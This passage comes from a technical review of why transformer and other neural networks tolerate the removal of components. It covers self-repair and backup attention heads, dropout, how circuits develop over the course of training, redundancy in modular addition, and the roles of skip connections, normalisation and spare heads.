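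There is some reason to expect failures during training to produce real backups as well. In the earlier toy model with two parallel paths, each of which fails one time in ten, the best fixed split has an expected loss of 0.053. If the second path can read the first path's output and supply whatever is missing, the combined output is wrong only when both paths fail, and the expected loss falls to 0.01. Training a transformer with failures would therefore reward later layers that compensate for earlier ones. Heads in the same layer cannot respond to each other, so they can only split the work.

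The dropout and LayerDrop studies above show that failures during training can make a network more tolerant of missing parts. None of them compared direct and total effects, so they do not show how much of this tolerance comes from components that respond when other parts are removed.

### What models without dropout show

Many recent language models do not use dropout. Their developers usually train them on so much text that each passage appears about once, which leaves little opportunity for overfitting. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether dropout is still useful under these conditions. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, with and without dropout.

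The models trained without dropout predicted text better than those trained with dropout. They also did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and slightly better on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training was still worse than not using it at all. In the larger Pythia model, a higher dropout rate did more harm.

These results would make sense if redundancy took up capacity that the models could otherwise use for prediction. But dropout also adds noise to training, and the larger Pythia model learned more slowly and less stably with it, so the loss in performance does not measure redundancy. By contrast, LayerDrop slightly improved a model trained on a much smaller dataset, which suggests that the effect of deliberate failures on performance depends on how much the model would otherwise overfit.

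Liu and colleagues also tried two methods of changing facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, which converts the gradient for a new fact into a change in the model's weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. ReFT, which changes the model's activations at several layers and leaves the original weights alone, worked about equally well in models trained with and without dropout.

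Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so that changing one copy may leave others that still produce the old answer. This would be redundancy in a strong sense, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang and Xu found in other networks that dropout also tends to lead to flatter minima, and a model that tolerates small weight changes might resist an edit even if it stored the fact only once. Deleting the parts that store a fact would test this more directly, but Liu and colleagues decided against such methods because earlier work had found that they do not isolate stored knowledge cleanly.

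Even if dropout does create extra copies, it cannot explain self-repair in models trained without it, such as the Chinchilla model in which McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect. Dropout could still affect self-repair, but without an otherwise identical Chinchilla model trained with dropout, we don't know whether it would have raised, lowered or left unchanged the 70 per cent compensation in the middle layers. The result also doesn't rule out natural dropout, because training without dropout removes only the failures that developers cause on purpose.

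Wang and colleagues' original explanation also remains possible for GPT-2 small. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 10 per cent. Ordinary dropout can disable a name mover without deleting the head's entire output, which it would almost never do. The usual form of attention dropout deletes individual links between the current position and earlier ones. If OpenAI used this form, each name mover would have lost its link to the correct name in about one pass in ten. At least one of the three would have lost it in 27 per cent of passes, and all three in one pass in a thousand. Failures this frequent could have led training to strengthen other heads that can copy names.

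Gong and colleagues used their method to add missing heads to circuits in eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families. In all eight, the selected heads worked better than random sets of the same size. Backup behaviour is therefore not unique to GPT-2, but the models differ in too many ways for a comparison with GPT-2 to isolate the effect of dropout.

No published study appears to compare self-repair in matched language models trained with and without dropout. Such a study might not require new training runs, because Liu and colleagues have released their code and pretrained models. Researchers could ablate the same kinds of components in both versions and compare their direct and total effects. They would need to account for the dropout models being worse at predicting text, since there is less to repair when the ablated component contributed less to the right answer.

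## Redundancy followed through the course of training

Most of the experiments so far examined finished networks. Many developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and these checkpoints can show whether a backup formed before, with or after its primary component. The order is most informative if the backup could do the job before the primary could, because failures of the primary then can't have created the backup, though they may have helped to preserve it. A backup that forms later may have developed because the primary kept failing, or because the backup took longer to learn something useful in its own right.

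### Several heads for one job

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs come to have several induction heads. Each input was two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. The labels were random for each input, so the network had to look up the answer in the input itself. Previous-token heads in the first layer linked each label to the image before it, and induction heads in the second layer found the label whose image matched the third one.

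The researchers used no dropout, yet several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads. Head 3 appeared first and became the strongest. Deleting it reduced the network's accuracy from 99.99 per cent to about 98 per cent, as did leaving it as the only active head in the layer, so the other heads together were roughly as good as Head 3. Deleting any one of the others had almost no effect. Because all eight heads are in the same layer, they perform the task in parallel rather than acting as backups that become active when another head is deleted.

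Singh and colleagues tested whether the network needs several heads by retraining it from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight heads. Every head learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore seem to be a by-product of fast learning. While the error is still large, gradient descent strengthens every head that reduces it, and nothing later removes the extra ones.

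The runs with a single head are also weak evidence against natural dropout. If updates often broke heads, a network with only one induction head would lose accuracy whenever that head broke, yet these networks reached the same final accuracy. However, short breakdowns could have contributed to their slower learning, and updates may do more damage in larger models.

Other heads became strong besides Head 3, although the theory of competing paths predicts that Head 3 should have left them little to learn, since an induction circuit has several steps that depend on each other. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network, even though it was the third slowest when trained alone, and Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 may have helped it. A likely reason is that the induction heads share the same previous-token heads. Once these work for one induction head, another has fewer steps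 left to learn.

Singh and colleagues ran a further experiment that fits this explanation. They used a method they call clamping, which fixes part of a network's computation at chosen values throughout training. When they used clamping to supply the first layer's results, the phase in which Head 3 learned the task shortened from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. A second copy of a circuit may therefore be much faster to learn than the first, even if no part of the network ever fails.

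### Heads that change roles

In language models, the attention heads that perform a function can change while the model's performance stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits for four tasks, including the name task, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers generally appeared after 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, as the models learned the task or just before. Copy suppression heads appeared in the same period.

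In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 continued sequences such as the days of the week, but lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 showed more of it. Performance on the tasks remained stable. The method for the name task also stayed the same, with name movers and copy suppression heads accounting for over 70 per cent of the measured effect on the answer. Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair contributes to this stability, but did not test this.

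These role changes look like the failures that natural dropout requires, since a working head stopped performing its function during ordinary training and the model still worked. But another head may have already taken over, leaving head 4.6 with little gradient to maintain its behaviour. We can't tell which happened first, because the later checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, whereas natural dropout concerns damage from single updates. Any breakdown that training repaired within a few hundred steps could also fall between checkpoints, so we can't tell from them how often components fail.

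*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) offers a possible example of the more informative order. It examines the heads that Pythia models use to make a verb agree with its subject. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 performed almost all of this task early in training. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end, while head 15.2 continued as a weaker second route. Head 15.2 developed this ability when it was one of the two leading heads, before head 13.7 became the primary one, so failures of head 13.7 can't have produced it.

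Such leftovers may be common, because no model in the study had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000. However, the study measured how necessary and how sufficient each head was for agreement, not whether head 15.2 contributes more when head 13.7 is missing, so we don't know whether head 15.2 is a backup in the sense used here. Failures of head 13.7 could also have helped keep head 15.2 in use.

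Other heads take on a function long after the model has learned it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) screened checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE for induction heads. Two-thirds of the induction heads in the finished models were identifiable within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of the training tokens, and the rest became identifiable later. Some of this redundancy may come from the architecture. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which heads also emerge in stages, and links their lasting redundancy partly to softmax. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so even a head with nothing useful to do must attend to something.

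### Suppression develops after copying

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation comes from opposition already present in the intact model. If so, measured self-repair should grow during training as the opposing components develop.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks one such component, a copy suppression head in Pythia-160M, through training. Early on, the model temporarily did worse than chance on the task studied. At step 2,000, when performance was lowest, the head gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second mention of a word. At step 3,000, as performance recovered, it gave 85 per cent. Its output continued to strengthen, from 1.3 at step 3,000 to 4.6 at step 5,000 and 6.2 at the end of training.

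Copying therefore came before suppression, as we would expect if the head learned to correct excessive copying. It could learn this without any component failing. But the study chose the head for its role in the finished model and then traced it back through training. Since heads change roles, a different head may have done some of the suppression earlier.

### Fine-tuning on the name task

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, measured how self-repair changes when training continues on a finished model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences of the name task for up to 100 passes. The self-repair of head 9.9, one of the three name movers, rose roughly linearly and then shifted abruptly. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused the rise, but they did not test this.

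The rest of the circuit, including the opposing heads, also became stronger. The correct name's average lead was 6.32 logits after one pass, 11.56 after three and 26.83 after 100. Head 10.10, originally a backup, began to act as a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits after three passes.

This general growth makes the rise in self-repair hard to interpret, because Chhabra and colleagues define self-repair in logits. Suppose a head's direct effect rises from 1 to 5 logits and later components still make up for half of it when the head is removed. Self-repair then rises from 0.5 to 2.5 logits, although the model restores the same share of the direct effect as before. That share would be a more useful measure. Stronger opposing heads would also increase self-repair, because removing head 9.9 would release more suppression.

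The number of heads in the circuit grew, as the suggested explanation requires. But the components that were not in the original circuit added 0.41 logits to the circuit's result after 100 passes, down from 2.2 after three. They may be backups that contribute little until other heads are removed, or they may matter little in any case. Removing them together with head 9.9 would help distinguish these possibilities. Fine-tuning again without dropout would test the other half of the explanation, and it would take little compute, since all of the fine-tuning in the study took 11 hours of GPU time.

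This experiment doesn't count against the by-product account, even though sentences of a single type give backup heads no other task that would maintain them. Fine-tuning was too short for unused weights to fade. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.1 and 636 steps per pass, an unused weight would lose at most about 6 per cent of its size in 100 passes. The backup heads also contribute to the name task itself, so their weights were still in use.

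The circuit kept growing long after the choice between the two names was settled. After a single pass, the average lead already made the correct name more than 500 times as probable as the wrong one. Failures aren't needed to explain this growth, because the loss falls slightly whenever the lead increases.

### Self-repair and the structure of the data

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, measured the Hydra effect at regular intervals while training two identical transformers on different artificial datasets. Both datasets contained sequences divided into segments. In one, a hidden topic influenced every segment of a sequence, so the network could predict certain tokens better by combining evidence from several segments. The other had similar surface statistics but no shared topic.

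The network trained with a shared topic showed the Hydra effect more clearly. In a larger experiment, a model trained on hierarchically structured text from an artificial grammar developed the effect, as did OLMo-1B, which was trained on ordinary text. A model trained on sequences without hierarchical structure did not.

Rohweder and colleagues explain this as a by-product of learning from several sources of evidence. If different parts of a text point to the same topic, different components can learn to read different parts. The evidence from these components adds up, but with diminishing returns. For example, suppose the support for the correct token is the square root of the number of sources. Four sources give 2 and three give 1.73, so losing one of four sources reduces the support by only 13 per cent.

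Their theorem goes further, stating that removing one of these specialised components does not lower the average support for the correct token at all. Diminishing returns alone do not imply this, as the example shows, and the theorem's claim does not hold for the Chinchilla model, in which removing a layer still did harm on average. Their score is the largest increase in any later layer's support for the correct token after they zero an earlier layer. Like the measure McGrath and colleagues used, it can't distinguish a backup from a component that stops opposing the answer.

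Still, the comparison is useful because the two small networks had the same design, so architecture alone can't explain the difference between them. Accidental failures alone can't easily explain it either, unless they were more common with one dataset than with the other. But the network whose data had no shared topic couldn't predict the key tokens as well, and it had no second source of evidence from which to build a backup. It therefore had less performance to lose in a failure and fewer ways to recover it, so failures could still have strengthened the backups in the other network.

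### Counting copies in modular addition

Researchers can count redundant pathways more easily in small networks trained on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock. With 12 hours, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Trained networks typically represent the numbers as positions on circles and add them by rotation. With p possible numbers, the logit for each candidate answer c to the sum of a and b is roughly

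logit(c) = sum over frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The frequency k determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. For a prime p, there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. At every frequency, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others, so one frequency is enough in principle to identify the correct answer. Each additional frequency is another way to compute the same answer.

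*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why training favours many frequencies. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all pairs of input numbers, between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one. Once the network gets every answer right, training can lower the loss further by widening the margin. Making all the weights larger would widen it, but a penalty on large weights limits this. As the penalty becomes very small, the network with the lowest loss approaches the largest margin possible for the size of its weights.

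Using several frequencies widens the margin. A wrong answer that scores almost as high as the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at others, so the sum separates the two clearly. The table shows this for p = 71, with 35 frequencies. The total amplitude is 1, divided equally among the frequencies in use, except in the last row, where one of the 35 has been removed.

| Frequencies | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Margin |
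|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| All 35 | 1 | −0.014 | 1.014 |
| 34 left after a deletion | 0.971 | 0.014 | 0.957 |

Using all the frequencies makes the margin about 260 times as large, and the network can then lose any one of them with little harm. This tolerance is by-product redundancy, because it follows from fitting the task better and nothing failed during training. When one frequency is deleted, the others contribute exactly as much as before, so the network does not repair itself either.

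Morwani and colleagues proved that every network with the largest possible margin uses every frequency at least once. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input. It assumes that the training data includes all pairs of numbers and that the size of the weights is measured in a particular way. Networks they trained under these conditions approached the predicted margin and used all the frequencies.

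Other networks often use fewer frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p already gives a substantial margin, which may explain the smaller number. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes a network with six main frequencies. Removing one had little effect, but removing more steadily reduced accuracy to chance.

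The random initial weights may also contribute to this variety. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron ends up with a single frequency and that the neurons are spread evenly over all possible frequencies. If 300 neurons each settled on one of 35 frequencies at random, the chance of at least one frequency being missing would be less than 1 per cent. A wide network could therefore learn every frequency without any pressure towards a larger margin.

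But the initial weights can't be the whole explanation. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) removed all but one frequency from a network's initial representation of the numbers. During training, the network recovered some of the missing frequencies and ended with four, which it used together to solve the task.

The order in which frequencies appear also fits the by-product account. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) presents a theory in which they emerge one at a time, each after a plateau in the loss. Later routes to the answer therefore form because they reduce the remaining error, and no earlier route has to fail first.

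The learning rule also affects how widely a network spreads its computation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared standard training using the Adam optimiser with a rule called DFC on modular addition with p = 31. When only the strongest frequencies were kept, networks needed an average of 6.7 of them to recover 95 per cent of their test accuracy after standard training, and 9.3 after DFC. A higher number means that more frequencies contribute to the computation, but also that no single frequency could replace the rest, so the count overstates the number of complete backups.

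### What the order of events leaves open

A network's architecture doesn't change during training, so architecture alone can't explain why redundancy grows. Protection against failures could explain it, but so could faster learning, a wider margin or the use of several sources of evidence. In modular addition, the same change that widens the margin also makes the network more tolerant of a deletion. If components had also failed during training, the margin and the tolerance would probably still have grown, and the checkpoints could look much the same.

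Measuring self-repair at more checkpoints would not remove this problem. Singh and colleagues point out that such measurements are correlational even when each one involves an ablation. Ablating a component at a checkpoint shows what it does at that moment, but not whether its development caused another component to develop. Their clamping experiments are better evidence about causes because they change the course of training. But these experiments removed heads or supplied parts of the computation, and did not measure the rate of accidental failures.

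## How much robustness comes from architecture and spare capacity

All checkpoints of a network share one architecture, so comparing them can't show how much of its robustness comes from the design. Three common features can make the loss of a part less harmful: skip connections, normalisation, and layers or heads that the task does not need. Only normalisation produces self-repair by itself. The others mainly reduce how much the part mattered before it was lost.

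### Skip connections

A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output. The residual stream of a transformer is built from such connections. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of skip connections by deleting single layers from trained image-recognition networks. For comparison, they trained a VGG network, an older design without skip connections, and gave all 15 layers the same width so that they could remove any layer and join its neighbours. Deleting any one of these layers reduced accuracy to chance, whereas networks with skip connections kept working after losing a layer.

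In a VGG network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so deleting a layer gives the next one an unfamiliar kind of input. Veit and colleagues describe a network with skip connections as a collection of paths. The signal can go through or around each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. Losing half the paths does less damage than one might expect. According to *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), the paths that matter in training are fairly short, and a network trained with only those paths performs about as well as the full one.

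A simple linear example shows why. Suppose that each of 50 blocks adds a tenth of its input to the stream. The output is then 1.1⁵⁰ times the input, and deleting one block divides it by 1.1. This removes half the paths through the network but only 9 per cent of its output. The average path passes through 25 blocks, or about 4.5 when paths are weighted by their contributions to the output.

Skip connections can explain why a network survives a deletion, but they do not explain self-repair. If two consecutive blocks each add 10% to their input, an input of 1 produces an output of 1.21. The first block has a direct effect of 0.1, but deleting it lowers the output by 0.11, to 1.1, because the second block then has less to amplify. The total effect is slightly larger than the direct effect, whereas self-repair would make it smaller.

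In transformers, neighbouring layers read similar inputs. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a simple map for each layer that turns the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. In Pythia-12B, a map trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss in quality. So if one layer is removed, the next probably still receives an input close to its usual one. The similarity declines with distance, which may be one reason even the model trained with LayerDrop performed badly after losing eight layers in a row.

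A residual connection around a layer does not help if later layers depend on something that only this layer writes. For example, layer 4 of Pythia-12B introduces very large values in two dimensions of the residual stream. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing such a dimension could drastically harm performance.

### Layers that contribute little

The place of normalisation in a layer affects how much late layers can contribute. The two main designs are

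pre-norm: new stream = stream + layer(normalised stream)

post-norm: new stream = normalised(stream + layer(stream))

Most current language models use pre-norm, which lets the residual stream grow. Suppose that every layer adds an output of length 1 in a random direction. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in many dimensions, so after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. The fifth layer then adds 1 to a stream of length 2 and turns it by about 27 degrees, while the 65th adds 1 to a stream of length 8 and turns it by only 7 degrees. Later layers normalise their input, so they respond only to the stream's direction, which changes very little if the 65th layer is lost. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this argument to explain why deeper layers in trained models write larger outputs, since a layer needs an output of length √L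 to overwrite the stream.

Larger outputs do not fully solve the problem. In controlled experiments, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that variance builds up along the stream and that deeper models use their layers less effectively. Researchers call this the curse of depth. It also affects training, because a layer that hardly changes the output gets little gradient.

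Interventions on trained models support the same conclusion. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of the models it studied do not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. Layers in a shallower model corresponded best to layers at the same relative depth in a deeper one, so the deeper model seems to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found that larger Qwen-2.5 models, in a range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, had more effective layers but about the same proportion of them. The models also did not use more layers for harder tasks.

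If 48 layers do the work of 24, each does about half as much, and losing one reduces performance less. Each layer's direct effect also falls, so this is load sharing rather than self-repair.

Post-norm keeps the residual stream at a constant length but weakens the skip connection. If each layer's output is as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, every normalisation divides the earlier contributions by √2. After ten layers, an early contribution has shrunk to about 3 per cent of its original length. We might therefore expect a post-norm model to depend more on its late layers and to be less robust to losing them.

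This is hard to test fairly because the designs do not train equally well. In the *LayerRoPE* (2026) experiments, post-norm models failed to train at 192 layers or more. Pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the result at 512 comes from a single run. Peri-norm, which normalises both before and after each sublayer (*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, 2026), reduces the growth of the stream, but its results in the *LayerRoPE* experiments got worse beyond 96 layers. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method did not prevent the post-norm and peri-norm models from breaking down with depth.

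How much a model uses its late layers also depends on how it is trained, so idle late layers are not a fixed consequence of the architecture. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested dividing the normalised input of layer l by √l, a design change that should help late layers contribute more, and found no clear benefit on three measures of depth use. Starting with few layers and adding more during training increased depth use, with or without this change.

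### How normalisation makes up for a lost head

Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, it divides the residual stream r by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. If w is the direction that scores the correct token,

logit = (w · r)/S

A head that adds h to the stream has a direct effect of D = (w · h)/S. Suppose we delete the head and hold the outputs of all other components fixed. The stream becomes r − h, with a new scale S′, so

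new logit = (w · r − w · h)/S′ = (S/S′)(logit − D)

The head's direct effect has fallen by D. Subtracting this change from the change in the logit gives

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)(logit − D)

This is positive if the stream gets shorter and the rest of the logit is positive. The new length follows from

|r − h|² = |r|² − 2 r · h + |h|²

so the stream gets shorter whenever r · h is more than half of |h|². The table shows the effect for a stream of length 10, a head output of length 1, a logit of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5. The cosine measures how closely the head's output aligns with the whole stream, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 perpendicular.

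| Cosine | S/S′ | Self-repair | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.985 | −0.21 | −0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.07 | −0.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.021 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.037 | 0.54 | +0.04 |

In the last row, deleting a helpful head raises the logit of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda observed this when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation can compensate.

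Resample ablation usually causes less of this repair because it replaces the head's output with another output, not with nothing. If the replacement has length 1 and is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, the self-repair in the third row falls from 0.30 to 0.22. Rushing and Nanda measured the scale for one head of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. On the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, the scale fell in 91 per cent of cases under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and every case under zero ablation.

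Rushing and Nanda suggest that the alignment arises because, when one head strongly favours the correct token, other components probably do too, so their outputs point partly in the same direction.

Zero ablation would cause some self-repair through arithmetic alone, even without agreement. Suppose 100 components have outputs that are equally long and nearly perpendicular, and each supplies a hundredth of the logit. Zeroing one shortens the stream by 0.5 per cent, so normalization scales up the rest of the logit by about 0.5 per cent, which restores half of the lost hundredth. If the component had supplied five hundredths, the same scaling would restore only a tenth of the loss. Replacing the component's output with an unrelated one of the same length keeps the stream's length unchanged on average, so it causes no repair.

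Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from any constant offsets, so it changes the model's confidence but not how it ranks the tokens. It does not restore the information that the head supplied. It also has less effect on measures based on the difference between two logits. A 2 per cent increase adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.05 to the correct name's lead of 2.57 in GPT-2 small.

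### Three estimates of its importance

Published estimates of how much normalisation contributes seem to disagree, but they describe different quantities.

| Study | What the researchers removed | What the share refers to | Share due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | A whole attention head | The self-repair after the removal | Possibly 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Three name movers | The backups' growth in importance | About 20% |
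| Ahmad and colleagues | The signal in one or two neurons | The change in later components' contributions | At most 4.5% |

Rushing and Nanda froze the outputs of all later components and compared runs with and without the normalisation scale also frozen. In their list of findings, they describe the 30 per cent as a possible share of the self-repair, not of the direct effect. These amounts are equal only if self-repair fully compensates for the lost direct effect. In the earlier example, with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, normalisation would supply 0.09 logits, whereas 30 per cent of the direct effect would be 0.15.

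The low figure from Ahmad and colleagues is unsurprising because they changed only one or two neurons, which probably altered the length of the stream much less than removing a whole head would. They also measured a later component's contribution as the difference between two runs with the same change to the core neurons, so a general shift in the output cancels out. Normalisation could still enlarge or reduce the contribution, but multiplying by a positive factor cannot turn opposition into support. Yet the Gemma neuron described earlier made that change as the dose moved from 1 to −1.

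When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and kept all normalisation scales at their original values, the AUC for recognising the backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Most of the backups' response therefore does not come from rescaling.

Rescaling can still hide backups from a method that ranks heads by how much their importance grows. Gong and colleagues' score squares the changes in the logits, so a 2 per cent rescaling increases the measured importance of every remaining head by about 4 per cent. A head with an importance of 1.00 would gain 0.04 without contributing to the repair, and would rank above a backup whose importance rose by 0.03, from 0.01 to 0.04. Freezing the scales removes the advantage that rescaling gives to heads that were already important.

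Normalisation can explain a substantial part of self-repair when a researcher removes a whole head and tracks a single logit. It explains much less of how particular later components respond, which is the most important evidence that backups exist.

### Spare layers in sorting networks

Spare capacity should allow a network to build backups, but it does not ensure that the network will. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort 16 numbers. Each network had two layers with one attention head per layer, although one attention layer is enough for the task. The training runs used the same data order but different initial weights.

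Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from trained networks that all sorted almost perfectly. Some still sorted every sequence correctly, while others got almost every sequence wrong. When both layers' initial weights had the same scale, 26 per cent of 100 networks needed the second layer. Raising the scale of the second layer's initial weights from 0.01 to 0.013 increased this to 100 per cent. Raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. All these networks had the same architecture and task, so neither determines how much a network depends on its second layer.

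In the networks that survived, the second attention layer was not a backup. It almost never attended to the number the network was about to output, and removing the first attention layer always left the network unable to sort. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first layer may have learned the task before the second received any useful gradient. This resembles the race between pathways in the theory of deep linear networks.

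The networks that used both layers did show some overlap. The first layer mostly handled numbers whose successor was close in value, and the second handled larger gaps. For consecutive numbers, most of these networks still predicted the next number correctly without the second attention layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced each layer in turn to attend to a wrong number, either layer alone could change the answer in about 20 per cent of cases with consecutive numbers. Both layers could therefore affect the output for small gaps, but only the second could for large ones. This partial redundancy fits the by-product account, since the two layers learned different but overlapping parts of one task.

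These networks also handled inputs that training practically never included. For networks trained on sequences of 32 numbers, a sequence of 32 consecutive integers has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹. The networks that used both layers had perfect accuracy on such sequences, while the others reached 0.89. Training cannot have favoured the two-layer solution for its accuracy on inputs that were absent from training. Likewise, a network's ability to survive a deletion is not evidence that training selected for that ability.

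Deeper networks varied even more. With four layers and equal initial scales, some of the 50 networks needed all four attention layers, some needed only the first three and some only the first two, but none worked with only one. When Gatmiry and colleagues halved the initial scale of every layer after the first, 14 of the 50 needed only the first layer.

### Spare heads

Extra heads in the same layer behaved differently from extra layers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer networks with two heads, either of which was large enough to do the task alone. Every network lost most of its accuracy when either head was removed. Networks with up to three heads per layer also needed every head in any layer they used. Removable heads in a used second layer were more common with four or eight heads per layer, but not universal.

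By contrast, the network in which Singh and colleagues studied induction heads could lose most of the eight heads in a layer with almost no effect. The tasks differ, so the number of heads may not be the only reason. But both studies trained networks on tasks that a single head could learn, and only one found much redundancy with few spare heads. A network can divide a job between two capable heads and come to depend on both.

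The result is also weak evidence against natural dropout in these small networks. If training updates had often disabled one of the two heads, networks in which either head could work alone would have had a lower loss. None of the 20 networks ended up that way. Updates may disable parts of larger models more often, though, and Gatmiry and colleagues did not measure damage during training.

Some researchers have argued that the design of attention makes redundant heads unavoidable. There is strong evidence that many heads are dispensable. Cirrincione (2026), in *INCRT*, cites work in which removing 38 of a translation model's 48 heads lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU points. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), an early study of that language model, found that many heads repeated the same attention patterns and that disabling some attention could even improve performance. But Cirrincione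 goes further and calls such redundancy a "necessary consequence of the architecture".

The argument concerns the matrix M that determines how strongly one token attends to another. Any square matrix is the sum of two parts:

M = (M + Mᵀ)/2 + (M − Mᵀ)/2

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The first part is symmetric and describes attention between two tokens that is equally strong in both directions. The other part is antisymmetric and describes attention that is stronger in one direction. For example,

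M = (2 3; 1 2) = (2 2; 2 2) + (0 1; −1 0)

where semicolons separate the rows. Cirrincione argues that because the architecture does not separate the two parts, training has to discover the separation for itself and uses more heads than it needs. He credits this explanation to Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025), in *The geometry of BERT*, and his own theorems do not prove it.

The decomposition is correct, but it doesn't imply that a network needs spare heads, because a single head can use the matrix in the example, which contains both parts. To show that redundancy is necessary, one would have to prove that training always spreads these functions over more heads than the task requires. The 20 two-head sorting networks are a counterexample to the general claim, since they used ordinary attention and had no removable heads.

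Cirrincione's theorems are about INCRT, a network that adds attention heads during training until a measure of uncaptured structure in the data falls below a threshold. He proves that the process stops and calls the result minimal, meaning that every remaining head captures enough of this structure. On an artificial task of classifying virus variants, INCRT stopped at 191 heads, but ordinary networks with a fixed number of heads reached 100 per cent accuracy with 32 or more. A network can therefore be minimal by INCRT's criterion and still have far more heads than the task needs.

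The experiments do not test for backups either. All used a single attention layer, so no later attention layer could respond to a missing head. Comparing trained networks of different sizes shows how many heads a task needs, but not whether the heads in one network can replace each other.

### Why changing the architecture changes the solution

Comparing networks trained with and without a design feature does not isolate the feature's direct effect on robustness, because the feature also affects what the network learns. In a network with skip connections, each layer can learn a correction to its input, while in a network without them, each layer has to produce a complete representation for the next. When Veit and colleagues deleted layers from both kinds of network, they were therefore removing parts that did different jobs. Their result shows how the two kinds of trained network respond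 to deletion, but not how much of the difference comes from having a route around the missing layer.

The sorting networks provide a more precise example. With 256 possible numbers, every network that learned the task needed its second attention layer when the embedding size (the number of dimensions in the stream) was 32, and none did when it was 80. The wider networks had learned a solution that never used that layer, so width was not protecting them against its loss. Making the task harder had the opposite effect. Nearly all networks needed only the first attention layer when there were 64 possible numbers, but most needed both when there were 512.

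Adding a head also changed more than spare capacity. Networks with one head per layer that didn't use their second attention layer failed on sequences much longer than those in training. With two heads per layer, every network could do without its second attention layer, yet all of them handled the longer sequences. Their first layers must have learned a more general solution.

Intervening on a trained network avoids this problem for some architectural features. Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation scales without altering the weights, so both sides of the comparison used the same learned solution. Skip connections cannot be tested this way, because a transformer's layers have learned to work with the whole residual stream, and cutting the connections after training would destroy the computation under study.

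### Choosing a control

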